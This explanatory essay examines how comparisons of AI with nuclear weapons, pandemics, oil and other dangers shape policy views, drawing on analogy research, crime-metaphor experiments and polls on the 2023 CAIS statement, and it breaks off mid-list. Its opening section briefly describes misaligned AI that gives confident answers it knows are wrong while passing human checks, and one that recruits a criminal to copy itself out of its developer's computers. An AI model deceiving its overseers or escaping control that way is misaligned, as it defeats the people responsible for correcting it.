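# Comparing AI Risk to Nuclear Weapons, Pandemics, Climate Change and Tobacco

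## What a comparison does and how to read one

People who warn about advanced AI often explain the danger by comparing it with one their listeners already know, such as the atomic bomb, a pandemic, climate change or the tobacco industry, and sometimes with an asteroid or the arrival of aliens. People who think the danger is overstated compare AI with electricity, fire, the printing press and the Y2K computer bug. "Advanced AI" covers the most capable present systems and their expected successors, up to systems that surpass people at most intellectual work. Few listeners have the training to examine such a system, so they often rely on the comparison instead. The comparison also suggests which policies to adopt. Someone who accepts that AI is like the bomb is already inclined to support inspections and treaties, while someone who accepts that it is like electricity is inclined to support little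 more than technical standards like those for wiring. Specialists also reason by comparison. In *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, participants reasoned about AI through analogies to other technologies, institutions and policy fields.

### What people fear from advanced AI

It helps to distinguish three fears about AI: misuse, accidents and misalignment. Misuse is harm that people deliberately do with AI, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. An accident is harm that nobody intended and the system did not predict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI agent running a power grid that causes a blackout by overloading a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment is an AI system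 pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. The paper's example is mild. A system gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it "knows", in a loose sense that the paper explains, that they are wrong. The larger fear is that a system far more capable than its overseers would pursue such aims and nobody could stop it.

These categories overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of its developer's computers, which would also be misuse. Others divide the risks differently. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises it, groups unreliable output and possible loss of control as "malfunctions", and adds systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Separating misuse, accident and misalignment is still useful because they call for different remedies.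 For misuse, Shah and colleagues propose security and restricted access, and for accidents, ordinary safety engineering such as testing. For misalignment, they propose better training and oversight, backed by controls that treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. The guards who keep thieves out of an arms depot are no remedy for a system that itself acts against its developer. It therefore helps to ask early which of these dangers a comparison refers to.

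### Source, target and the conclusions that travel between them

A comparison uses something familiar, the source, to explain something else, the target. An analogy is a comparison that claims relations in the source also hold in the target, so that conclusions about the source can be applied to the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the basic form of the argument: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons, as the Earth does, and he concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants. These similarities were a fair reason to wonder about life on Mars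 but very weak evidence for it.

A metaphor describes one thing in words used for another, often without stating the comparison. People "attack" a position in an argument and "defend" their own. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made that example famous, and Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* reports that many scholars now use their method to study how people talk about chatbots. "The AI race" is also a metaphor. It implies a finishing line and a prize for coming first without stating that either exists, and a listener may plan as if both did. Some metaphors imply much less. Gentner and Markman (1997) contrast "a moon like a silver coin", which rests on looks, with "two lovers like twin compasses", which rests on a relation between two things.

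Much later research on analogy builds on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983). Gentner observed that an analogy can be good even when its two sides share few features. A battery and a reservoir differ in size, shape, colour and substance, but people find the comparison satisfactory because both store potential energy and release it to drive something else. Gentner therefore separated attributes from relations. An attribute belongs to one object, as in LARGE(x), while a relation holds between two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). Relations can also link other relations, as when CAUSE ties one event to another.

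On Gentner's account, a listener who hears that the atom is like the solar system first pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. The listener then discards the sun's attributes, such as its yellow color, and tries to keep the relations, so that REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) becomes REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus). But listeners do not carry over the relation that the sun is hotter than the planets. Gentner explains this by what she called systematicity, which means that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, above all a causal one, to relations that stand alone. The sun's greater mass, its attraction and the motion of the planets form a system in which a change to one requires the others to change, and the sun's heat is not part of it.

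Systematicity also explains why analogies lead people to new conclusions. Once listeners have matched part of a system in the source to the target, they tend to fill in the rest from what they know of the source. The conclusions they draw about the target this way, whether or not the speaker intended them, are called carried-over inferences. These inferences may be false. Gentner wrote that their plausibility is "a separate matter" from the process that generates them, and Gentner and Markman call them "only guesses", which someone must check by other means.

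Studies that Gentner describes support the preference for relations. Participants wrote out what comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" meant to them, and judges sorted each statement as attribute or relation. Relations were more common, and participants rated as most apt the analogies for which they had written the most relational information. Recalling a source seems to depend more on surface resemblance. *Analogy* (2025), an encyclopedia entry by Gentner, reports a study by Trench and Minervino in which people had to make a persuasive case about a situation that matched the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. Surface and structure often go together in ordinary life, so relying on surface resemblance is more reasonable than it may sound,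 and experts are better at recalling cases that share only the structure. Still, the first comparison that comes to mind may do so because of surface resemblance, which is weak evidence that its causal relations fit.

### Four steps for reading a comparison

Structure-mapping suggests a practical way to take any comparison apart:

1. Name the relation that is supposed to hold in both source and target.
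2. List the carried-over inferences, including those that the speaker left unsaid.
3. Mark the disanalogies, meaning the differences that break one of those inferences.
4. Say which policy still stands once the broken inferences are gone.

People get the third step wrong most often, because they count every difference as an objection. For example, AI is not radioactive, but that matters to the nuclear comparison only if some inference depends on radiation, such as one about how easy it is to detect a hidden stockpile. Gentner's tests for an inference are stricter and more useful. The pairing of parts must be consistent, the inference must not contradict what is known about the target, and, where the comparison serves a goal, the inference should bear on that goal.

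A comparison can still be useful when it contains a real disanalogy. The astronomer Johannes Kepler proposed that some power from the sun moves the planets, and he compared it to light, which also crosses space unseen and has its effect on arrival. Gentner and Markman recount that he then asked whether the power could be eclipsed, as light can. He decided that it could not and concluded that the power and the light must be different things, but he kept the rest of the comparison. Hatz (2025) makes the equivalent point about policy in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI is, on this view, itself a lesson. Step four can therefore end with a policy to adopt, a policy to avoid, or a clearer question.

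The slogan "data is the new oil" is a good first example because we can assess it mostly without deciding whether AI is dangerous. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas discusses it in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review of the metaphors that people use for AI and related technology. The slogan roughly means that companies gather data as a raw material, refine it, and gain wealth and power over everyone who depends on the product. It implies that data is a commodity to trade, that it belongs to whoever "extracts" it, and that states should compete for supplies of it. It also implies that what happened to the data before anyone collected it doesn't matter, just as nobody cares what happened to oil before it was extracted.

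Data differs from oil in several ways. Any number of people can use copies of the same dataset, while a barrel of oil burns once, so one country's gain need not be another's loss. Data is also less interchangeable. A refinery can make fuel from crude out of many different fields, but a collection of chest X-rays can't be used to train a system to translate Finnish, which undermines the idea of comparing countries by their total data. Maas cites criticism that the oil metaphor skews assessments of how competitive states are in data for military AI. The most serious difference is that much data records what people did, said or suffered, and those people may have a claim over its use. Maas quotes criticism that the metaphor leaves out questions of "misappropriation or exploitation". The inference about ownership is weak even for oil, since in most countries the state owns the oil in the ground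 and charges companies for taking it.

The comparison supports a narrower claim than the slogan. A company that alone holds data its competitors need can have power over a market, and a competition authority has reason to look into that. The comparison doesn't support a race to stockpile data or a rule that whoever collects data owns it.

Trying a different source on the same target also helps, because each source leads to different conclusions. Maas describes three alternatives to comparing data with oil. Comparing data to sunlight presents it as a plentiful public resource for everyone to pool and share, and draws attention away from individual privacy. Calling it a public utility suggests public investment and new institutions to look after it. Calling it labour suggests ownership rights for the individuals who generate it. These alternatives have disanalogies too. For example, data can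 include people's medical histories, unlike sunlight.

### Maas's survey of comparisons for AI

Maas's review collects 55 analogies for AI itself and sorts them by the aspect of the technology each concerns. He also notes what each one brings to policymakers' attention.

| Group | Concerns | Some of the analogies | What one of them draws attention to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Black box, brain, alien | Black box: opacity, missing accountability |
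| Operation | How AI works | Agent, evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids" | Agent: response to goals and incentives, harmful interactions between systems |
| Relation | How people relate to AI | Tool, animal, slave, "mind children" | Tool: reliability and engineering |
| Function | How people use AI | Weapon, nuclear weapons, the new electricity or fire | Nuclear weapons: geopolitics, races between states, proliferation |
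| Impact | Unintended risks and side effects | Toxin, "algorithmic black swan" | Toxin: decay of online information |

The collection is broad but has gaps for readers interested in warnings, with no separate entries for pandemics, climate change or tobacco. Some entries also have conflicting implications. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* points out that calling AI a black box suggests nobody can understand its workings, while calling it an organism suggests researchers can study its development and behaviour as biologists study an animal's.

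Maas argues that such comparisons influence five stages in the development of a technology and the law that governs it. The first is invention. He relays the argument that engineers kept believing in electric cars in the early 2000s, after General Motors cancelled its EV1, partly because they had come to think of the car as a "computer on wheels". In the Soviet Union, official philosophers rejected the comparison between man and machine, and research moved away from machines that think; the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The second stage is study, where a comparison affects which disciplines research the technology. On one account, lawyers engaged more readily with software once they saw code as similar to legal text.

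The third stage is the political agenda. Maas reports that campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines succeeded in part by emphasizing the injuries, and that a similar appeal has done less for the campaign against "killer robots". The fourth stage is the framing of the policy itself. Officials who call AI a "product" turn to product-safety law, which comes too late for risks that arise during development and fits poorly where the harm is to a fundamental right. (The next section covers the best-known experiment on this stage, in which participants read about crime as a beast or as a virus.) The last stage is legislation and the courts. Artists who sued the makers of AI image generators called the systems "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Some critics replied that the system is more like an "art inspector" who measures pictures without keeping any.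 A judge who accepts either description has already settled much of the copyright question.

These cases show that people with opposed interests fight over comparisons, and sophisticated litigants would hardly bother if they thought the choice made no difference. The cases do not show how large the difference is. For example, the US military described the internet as a "domain" of conflict, like land, sea and air, and later had a Cyber Command. But a military that wanted a larger role in cybersecurity had every reason to choose that word, so it is hard to tell how much the word itself contributed. Maas's review gathers other people's arguments about such episodes and contains no measurements of its own.

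Maas's advice on judging comparisons is more cautious than his examples suggest. In his view no comparison is exactly wrong, though some are weaker than others, and one that serves a particular aim well may serve another badly. He would have policymakers ask which features a comparison highlights, which it obscures, and what else they could have compared AI to. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) is more critical. It calls the inherited metaphors "faulty", speaks of an "analogy trap", and proposes that law should treat AI as a societal actor alongside states, firms and individuals. That proposal has the same problem, since readers will carry over to AI what they already believe about states and firms. The paper is more convincing on the harm a bad comparison can do. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) similarly warns that entrenched metaphors are hard to dislodge even after their faults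 are widely known, and Maas also worries about unsuitable analogies becoming fixed in law.

Maas's caution applies to comparisons but not to the inferences people draw from them. A court can reject the claim that data belongs to whoever collects it, and an astronomer can test the claim that other planets have inhabitants. A comparison that leads to a false inference may still be useful for another purpose. A diplomat worried about rivalry between states can learn a good deal from nuclear history, but an official writing rules for AI in hiring will find almost nothing there and would do better to start from employment law.

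## What experiments show about metaphors, analogies and policy views

A comparison can change which policy people prefer, but in experiments the change is usually a few percentage points, and some researchers have found none. Most of this research concerns subjects other than AI. Psychologists have studied crime the most, and two teams disagreed for several years about the effect of a single word. They were testing for a framing effect, a change in opinion caused by how an issue is presented when the facts stay the same.

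### Crime as a beast or a virus

For *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half that it was a virus infecting the city. A later phrase repeated the metaphor, and the crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version a student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and reform (finding root causes, improving schools, reducing poverty). Enforcement made up 74% of answers from students who read about a beast and 56% from those who read about a virus.

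The two psychologists had expected people to carry over these inferences. They had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Those respondents wanted to hunt the beast and then cage or kill it. For the virus, they wanted to find the source, look for a vaccine and teach residents to avoid infection.

Four online experiments followed. In one, the two versions differed by a single word, and the gap was almost as large: 71% of people who read "Crime is a beast" proposed enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "Crime is a virus". In another, participants supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report without any metaphor. About 64% of each group proposed enforcement, so the words affected people's proposals only when they were read as a description of crime, not when they just brought hunting or medicine to mind.

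In the last two experiments, participants chose which aspect of the city they would investigate before giving advice. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. When the metaphor came at the end, the difference disappeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people read the ambiguous phrases that follow it, such as "defense systems have weakened". That is plausible, but the evidence is one comparison between two samples of fewer than 200 people.

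Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them. In the first experiment, 3% said it had, and most cited the crime statistics instead. The most striking claim was that the one-word metaphors shifted answers by about 18 to 22 points, more than the 8-point difference between Republicans and other participants.

People rarely have to invent a policy, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) next asked participants to rank four or five options in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*. Across three experiments with 939 people, 42% of those who read "beast" ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 31% of those who read "virus". Participants who could not remember the metaphor soon afterwards were as likely to choose a policy that matched it as those who could.

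### A follow-up that found nothing, and the reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the earlier studies had no literal version, so nobody could tell whether "beast" had moved people towards enforcement, "virus" had moved them away from it, or both. They added a version that called crime a "problem". They also wrote versions that left out phrases, such as "regain its strength", that could prolong either metaphor. In two of their four experiments, they asked about policy both before and after the reading. One experiment was in Dutch and concerned the real city of Almere. In the other three, American participants read about Addison.

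The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the experiments. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement, for a score from 0 to 2. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Reading about crime at all had a much clearer effect. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before the text to 1.15 after it, whichever word the text used.

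In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) traced the null result to one of the five policies, a proposal for neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement because raters in 2011 had given it an average of 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). New raters in 2014 gave it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that attitudes had changed, partly because of prominent news stories about race and policing. They reclassified the policy as reform, combined part of Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own, and found the effect in the direction they had predicted, at 34% to 30%. Under the old classification, the effect in the same data was reversed, with "virus" readers more inclined to enforcement.

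Another new experiment avoided the problem by offering only two policies, street patrols and school reform. Patrols were the choice of 61% of those who read the "beast" metaphor and 53% of those who read the "virus" metaphor.

The table shows the share of people who favoured enforcement in the main experiments. The 2014 row uses the old classification system, and the five-policy row for 2015 includes some of the same people, classified under the new system.

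| Year | Task | People | Beast | Virus | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Propose a solution, metaphor repeated | 485 | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| 2011 | Propose a solution, one-word metaphor | 253 | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| 2011 | Choose a topic to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% | 18 |
| 2013 | Choose the best of four or five policies | 939 | 42% | 31% | 11 |
| 2014 | Rank five policies, first choice | 697 | 53% | 55% | −2 |
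| 2015 | Rank five policies, first choice | 876 | 34% | 30% | 4 |
| 2015 | Choose between two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% | 8 |

### What is left of the crime result

There is fairly good evidence that the word changed people's choices. Even without classifying the policies, the two groups in the 2015 data spread their first choices differently across the five options, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in a thousand. But most of the difference came from neighbourhood watch, which 32% of "virus" readers and 20% of "beast" readers chose. Whether the metaphor moved people in the direction it implies therefore depends on what they thought a neighbourhood watch was for. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also say they found the pattern in Steen's data and then followed it up, so they did not fix the new classification before seeing any results. The experiment with two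 policies is better evidence because it needs no reclassification, although its result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A German replication adds little. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) tested 115 people and reported a successful replication. But their result relied on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient because it checks for a difference in only one direction, and on leaving out the 26% of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they counted those answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

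The effect of a one-word metaphor is probably real and probably below ten points. Later estimates do not support the claim that it exceeds the difference between the parties. In 2015 Thibodeau and Boroditsky themselves put the metaphor's effect at 5 to 7 points and the gap between Republicans and others at 10 to 20. They argue that speakers outside the laboratory repeat and elaborate their metaphors, which could have a larger effect. That is possible, but the 2011 version that repeated its metaphor had only a slightly larger effect than the one-word version, and Steen and colleagues found no difference when they removed the supporting phrases.

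The reply also gives a good reason to choose control wordings carefully. Readers rated how severe each wording made crime seem on a 101-point scale, and "problem" averaged 58 while "beast" and "virus" were near 80. Someone who tests a vivid comparison against a flat description may therefore be measuring alarm instead of the particular inferences the comparison invites. Calling crime a "horrific problem" raised the average to 81, but readers still found that phrase much more conventional than either metaphor.

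### Historical analogies and the war on climate change

Policymakers argue from historical analogies more often than from animal metaphors. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students an invented crisis in which an aggressive neighbour threatened a small democracy, with added details that were irrelevant to the decision. Some students read of a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall and refugees fleeing in boxcars, which recalled the Second World War and the failure to stop Hitler at Munich in 1938. Others read of Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during the Vietnam War, and refugees in small boats. The students given the Second World War cues recommended more forceful intervention, though they did not rate the crisis as more similar to that war than the other students did.

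Gilovich's cues were hidden, but presidents also use analogies openly, as when they invoke Munich. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three survey experiments on 4,444 Americans, in which a president justified a foreign policy with or without a historical analogy. With the analogy, the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The analogy worked better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, so the benefit may come from offering a reason at all. An advocate with a good direct argument would probably gain little by replacing it with an analogy.

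Blair and colleagues conclude that the balance of earlier evidence on analogies in politics pointed to weak effects or none. They also note that opposing leaders can draw analogies to the same historical event. Lyndon Johnson cited the Munich agreement against conciliation in Vietnam, and Vladimir Putin has cited it to justify aggression against Ukraine.

In 2017, the psychologists Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau reported an experiment in which people read about efforts against climate change described as either a "war" or a "race", two metaphors that are also common in talk about AI. Readers of the "war" version saw more urgency and risk, and said they were more willing to save energy, than readers of the "race" version. Both words suggest effort against an opponent, but losing a war can do more lasting harm than losing a race.

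War metaphors can also lead people to conclusions that the metaphors' users do not want. Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, review research on describing illness as a war. Some of it links the metaphor to a more positive view of patients, and some links it to depression among patients and to fatalism about the disease, which a campaigner would miss by measuring only urgency.

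### How large the average effect is

According to Ahrens and colleagues, three meta-analyses, which estimate an average effect across many experiments, found that metaphors persuade slightly better than literal wording. These include Sopory and Dillard's in 2002 and one by Brugman and colleagues in 2019. The effects varied a good deal between studies. Some experiments found no advantage, and in a few the metaphor made the text less persuasive.

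Sopory and Dillard's average correlation was about 0.07. If about half of an audience supports a policy, that corresponds to a gap of about 7 percentage points between those who read the metaphor and those who read the literal text, for example 53.5% against 46.5%. The gap shrinks when opinion is lopsided, to about 4 points if nine people in ten already agree.

The two-policy crime experiment fits this scale, with a gap of about 8 points and an effect size of 0.09 on a similar measure, Cohen's *w*. Researchers conventionally call a *w* of 0.1 small and 0.3 medium, so a medium effect on an evenly divided question would be a gap of about 30 points. None of the experiments described here produced a gap near that size.

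A meta-analysis of metaphor against literal wording estimates how much more persuasive a text is when it uses a metaphor. The crime experiments instead compared two metaphors that imply different policies, which is closer to the choice between comparing AI to nuclear weapons and comparing it to electricity. Both kinds of study find single-digit gaps in their better-powered versions. A change of 7 points could decide a close referendum, but most experiments measure the change minutes after people have read one text.

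### Novelty and prior opinion

Advertisers like fresh metaphors because working one out can be pleasant, and that pleasure may make people like the message more. Ahrens and colleagues tested this with an invented newspaper article that urged the United Nations to intervene in a conflict. The article said war would leave a region "trapped" (a conventional metaphor), "entangled" (a novel one) or "involved" (the literal wording), depending on the version. In the first experiment, with 331 people, readers thought the version with novel metaphors was better written and more believable than the literal one, and people who rated the text highly also tended to favour the policy. The policy's average rating differed little, at 4.91 with novel metaphors and 4.75 with literal wording on a seven-point scale.

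Two further experiments with a shorter article did not repeat that pattern. Instead, readers who noticed the novelty enjoyed the text more, and those who enjoyed it more supported the policy more. The experiments randomized only the wording, so people who already liked the policy may have enjoyed the article more for that reason. Novelty is therefore a weak reason to prefer one comparison over another.

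People's existing beliefs matter more. In the two experiments where Steen and colleagues asked for opinions beforehand, people's earlier preferences strongly predicted their later ones, but the metaphor did not. In the 2011 and 2013 crime studies, the metaphors affected Republicans less than Democrats and independents. Thibodeau and Boroditsky doubt that Republicans resist framing in general. They cite a study in which Republicans became much more favourable to a carbon charge when it was called an "offset" instead of a "tax", while Democrats supported it under either name. On this reading, people resist a frame when they already hold a firm view on the issue. Similarly, in a Chilean study that Blair and colleagues cite, comparing police brutality to repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it, such as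 those on the left.

Comparisons may have more effect when the subject is unfamiliar, but they don't always work even then. Steen and colleagues mention the hypothesis that a metaphor has an effect only when readers need it to understand the topic, and most people think they understand crime. Solar geoengineering is a better test, because few people have heard of it. It would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, for instance with particles that aircraft release high in the atmosphere. *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering*, a review by Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023), reports that people in a British survey were more supportive when they read that the method resembled natural processes such as volcanic eruptions. In an American experiment, however, describing it as natural or unnatural made no difference to support for research.

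### Time and rival frames

Few researchers check whether an effect lasts. Bolsen and colleagues did, in an experiment that combined favourable and unfavourable frames for geoengineering and questioned people again after about five days. They describe the effects as powerful and durable. Most experiments follow people for less time, but five days is still short compared with the months a legislature spends considering a bill. The frames were also detailed arguments about matters such as risk and effectiveness, so the result is weak evidence that the effects of a one-line comparison would last as long.

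A brief metaphor could have lasting effects by influencing what information people look for next. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 experiment, the "beast" readers chose to look into police and prisons more often than the "virus" readers did. The researchers suggest that people who seek out such information might strengthen their first impression each time. However, the experiment measured only one choice and did not follow anyone through later ones.

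Outside the laboratory, people usually hear both sides. Bolsen and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which a message about scientific agreement increased support for geoengineering research when people read about the benefits, but not when they read about both benefits and risks. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported experiments on competing frames, using disputes over urban growth and over an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the influence of frames but did not eliminate it, and the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it. People who have heard AI compared to both the bomb and electricity are in much the same position, so an experiment that presents only one of those comparisons will probably overstate its effect. It also follows that repeating a weak comparison is a poor way to counter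 a stronger one.

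## How the public has responded to comparisons for AI

Nobody appears to have run a large randomized trial that compares AI to nuclear weapons, a pandemic, climate change, the tobacco industry and an alien arrival, and measures which comparison changes people's views. The existing evidence is less direct. Pollsters have asked whether people agree with one famous comparison, which shows how many accept it but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Other researchers have collected the metaphors that people choose for themselves. Three teams have run randomized experiments on messages about AI, which can show cause and effect, but most of the messages did not compare AI to a familiar danger.

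### The 2023 statement and the polls on it

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a statement of a single sentence. It said that the world should treat reducing the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

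The CAIS statement likens AI to pandemics and nuclear war only in that all three deserve attention, and it leaves open how much AI deserves relative to the other two. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* distinguishes three readings. Some people may think the signatories meant that AI matters just as much as nuclear war, some that it belongs to roughly the same class of danger, and some only that it should be somewhere on the list.

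Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys American opinion on AI, found in 2023 that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Other pollsters have used the same wording since. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two of those polls and adds a survey of its own.

| Date | Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
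| 2023 | American adults (Rethink Priorities) | 59% |
| July 2023 | 1,001 American voters (YouGov, for the AI Policy Institute) | 70% |
| 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates (Harvard Undergraduate Association) | about 40% |
| March 2026 | 89 people at a Harvard book talk, before it began | 93% |
| March 2026 | The same 89 people afterwards | 96% |

The newest figures are also the least representative. The 89 people had chosen to attend a talk by Nate Soares on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about superintelligence. It is unsurprising that 93% of his audience agreed before the talk. The two national figures date from 2023 and are too old to quote as current opinion. The table does not show a trend, because each poll asked a different population.

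### Why some people disagreed

Later in 2023, Rethink Priorities put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed, probably a little over 300 people, and the researchers sorted their comments by theme. The most common theme, in 36% of the comments, was that other priorities mattered more. In 23.4%, people said AI would not cause extinction, and in 21.6% they said it was not a threat yet. Some comments fell under several themes.

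Many people who mentioned other priorities referred to the dangers named in the statement. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote, and another found it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war". These comments suggest a backlash, in which the comparison makes some people take AI less seriously than they would have without it. If so, the signatories lost support by comparing AI to such serious dangers.

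The survey can't show that this happened. Everyone read the same sentence, so there is no way to tell how many people would have disagreed with a version that left out pandemics and nuclear war. People who have to explain an answer also tend to use whatever words are in front of them. Someone who had never worried about AI could easily write that nuclear war is worse, because the question had just mentioned it. Objectors also raised climate change particularly often, even though it isn't in the statement.

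Surveys from before the statement also suggest that Americans ranked AI below these other dangers. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war was picked by 42%, a pandemic by 8% and AI by 4%, which put AI behind an asteroid impact. In 2018, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about global risks for a report from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, respondents on average put the likelihood of harmful consequences from AI at 45%, compared with 49% for weapons of mass destruction, 50% for the spread of infectious diseases and 56% for a failure to address climate change. They expected weapons of mass destruction to do much more damage than AI, but rated the impact of AI and climate change about equally.

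Many objectors may therefore have already held the ranking they reported. The statement may still have made them more likely to object by bringing that ranking to mind, but only an experiment could distinguish between these two explanations.

Disagreeing with the statement also doesn't necessarily mean opposing action on AI. In the April 2023 poll, only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction, but 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate it the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Later that year, one person who rejected the statement's claim about priorities still wrote that AI "does need to be controlled, like nuclear weapons". Rethink Priorities writes that comparisons with other major threats might provoke backlash, but that it is not clear from its data that this is happening.

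The FDA question is also a comparison, and it shows why separate polls can't establish how comparisons affect public opinion. Monmouth University asked a very similar question in January 2023 and found 55% in favour, 15 points fewer than Rethink Priorities found three months later. Most framing experiments on other subjects find effects smaller than 15 points. A gap between two polls that use different comparisons is therefore very weak evidence that the comparisons caused it.

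### Objections that a graver comparison does not answer

Some people disagreed with the statement because they did not see how AI could do such harm. In the follow-up survey, 8.8% of those who disagreed said AI would remain under human control. Most of them thought this was inherent to AI. "AI will always rely on humans", one wrote, and another asked why nobody could just shut the computer off. Fewer thought regulation would keep it under control. Another 5% said AI could not cause harm, usually because it isn't sentient or has no emotions.

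These percentages probably understate how common the beliefs are, since they include only people who raised the point without prompting. Neither belief is a good reason for confidence. Developers train advanced AI systems instead of writing out each behaviour as a rule, so a system can turn out misaligned. A system also doesn't need feelings to do damage, since an AI agent could black out a power grid by accident.

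A comparison with nuclear war does little to correct either belief. A warhead has no feelings or plans, and people have to decide to launch it, so someone who thinks AI only does what people tell it can accept the comparison and keep that view. An explanation of how a system could act against its developers' wishes might change this person's mind. Rethink Priorities suggests that advocates might gain support by making those arguments more widely known, although it did not test whether hearing them changes anyone's opinion.

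The "not yet" objection is now the most dated. One person in 2023 wrote that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't take dictation reliably. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems have since become capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad and increasingly operate as agents. Fewer people may now think the danger is far off, but this is a guess, since the survey hasn't been repeated recently. Some people probably also meant that society can wait to act until AI is dangerous, and better AI systems don't answer that objection. Rethink Priorities proposes arguing that preparations take time, which doesn't require claiming that the danger is close.

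### The metaphors people choose for themselves

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". They collected answers in 12 of the months from May 2023 to August 2024. They removed unusable answers, including those that seemed to be written by a chatbot, and sorted most of the remaining metaphors, about 11,800 in all, into 20 groups. Some people compared AI to a tool, a library or a brain, and others to a friend, a god or a thief.

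The researchers also used language models to score how humanlike, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. To score "AI is a teacher" for human likeness, for example, a model estimates how much more probable "He is a teacher" is than "It is a teacher". Over the period, human likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%.

People who called AI a thief trusted it less and were less willing to use it, while those who called it a god or a brain tended to be more trusting and more willing. Together, the metaphor groups and the scores accounted for about 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI. That is a fairly strong relationship for answers to one open question.

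But this is a correlation. An illustrator who thinks an AI company took her work without permission will call AI a thief because she already distrusts it, while hearing someone else use the word might not change the view of a person without that experience. The survey can't show whether metaphors shape attitudes, reflect them, or both, because nobody assigned the metaphors at random. Its measures of trust and willingness to use AI also don't directly show which policies people support. A person can trust a chatbot with her tax return and still want the government to inspect the company that made it.

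The survey is more useful for learning what an audience already believes. Cheng and colleagues report that women, older people and people of color were more likely to describe AI in human terms. The researchers had expected some of these groups to trust AI less, but older people and people of color tended to trust it more. A speaker who assumes that everyone already thinks of AI as a machine will be wrong about much of the audience.

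### The arms race experiment

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, which they published in 2019, included an experiment on rivalry between the United States and China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the main results. All 2,000 participants read that an AI arms race was beginning between the two countries. A quarter of them read nothing else. The others also read one of three messages:

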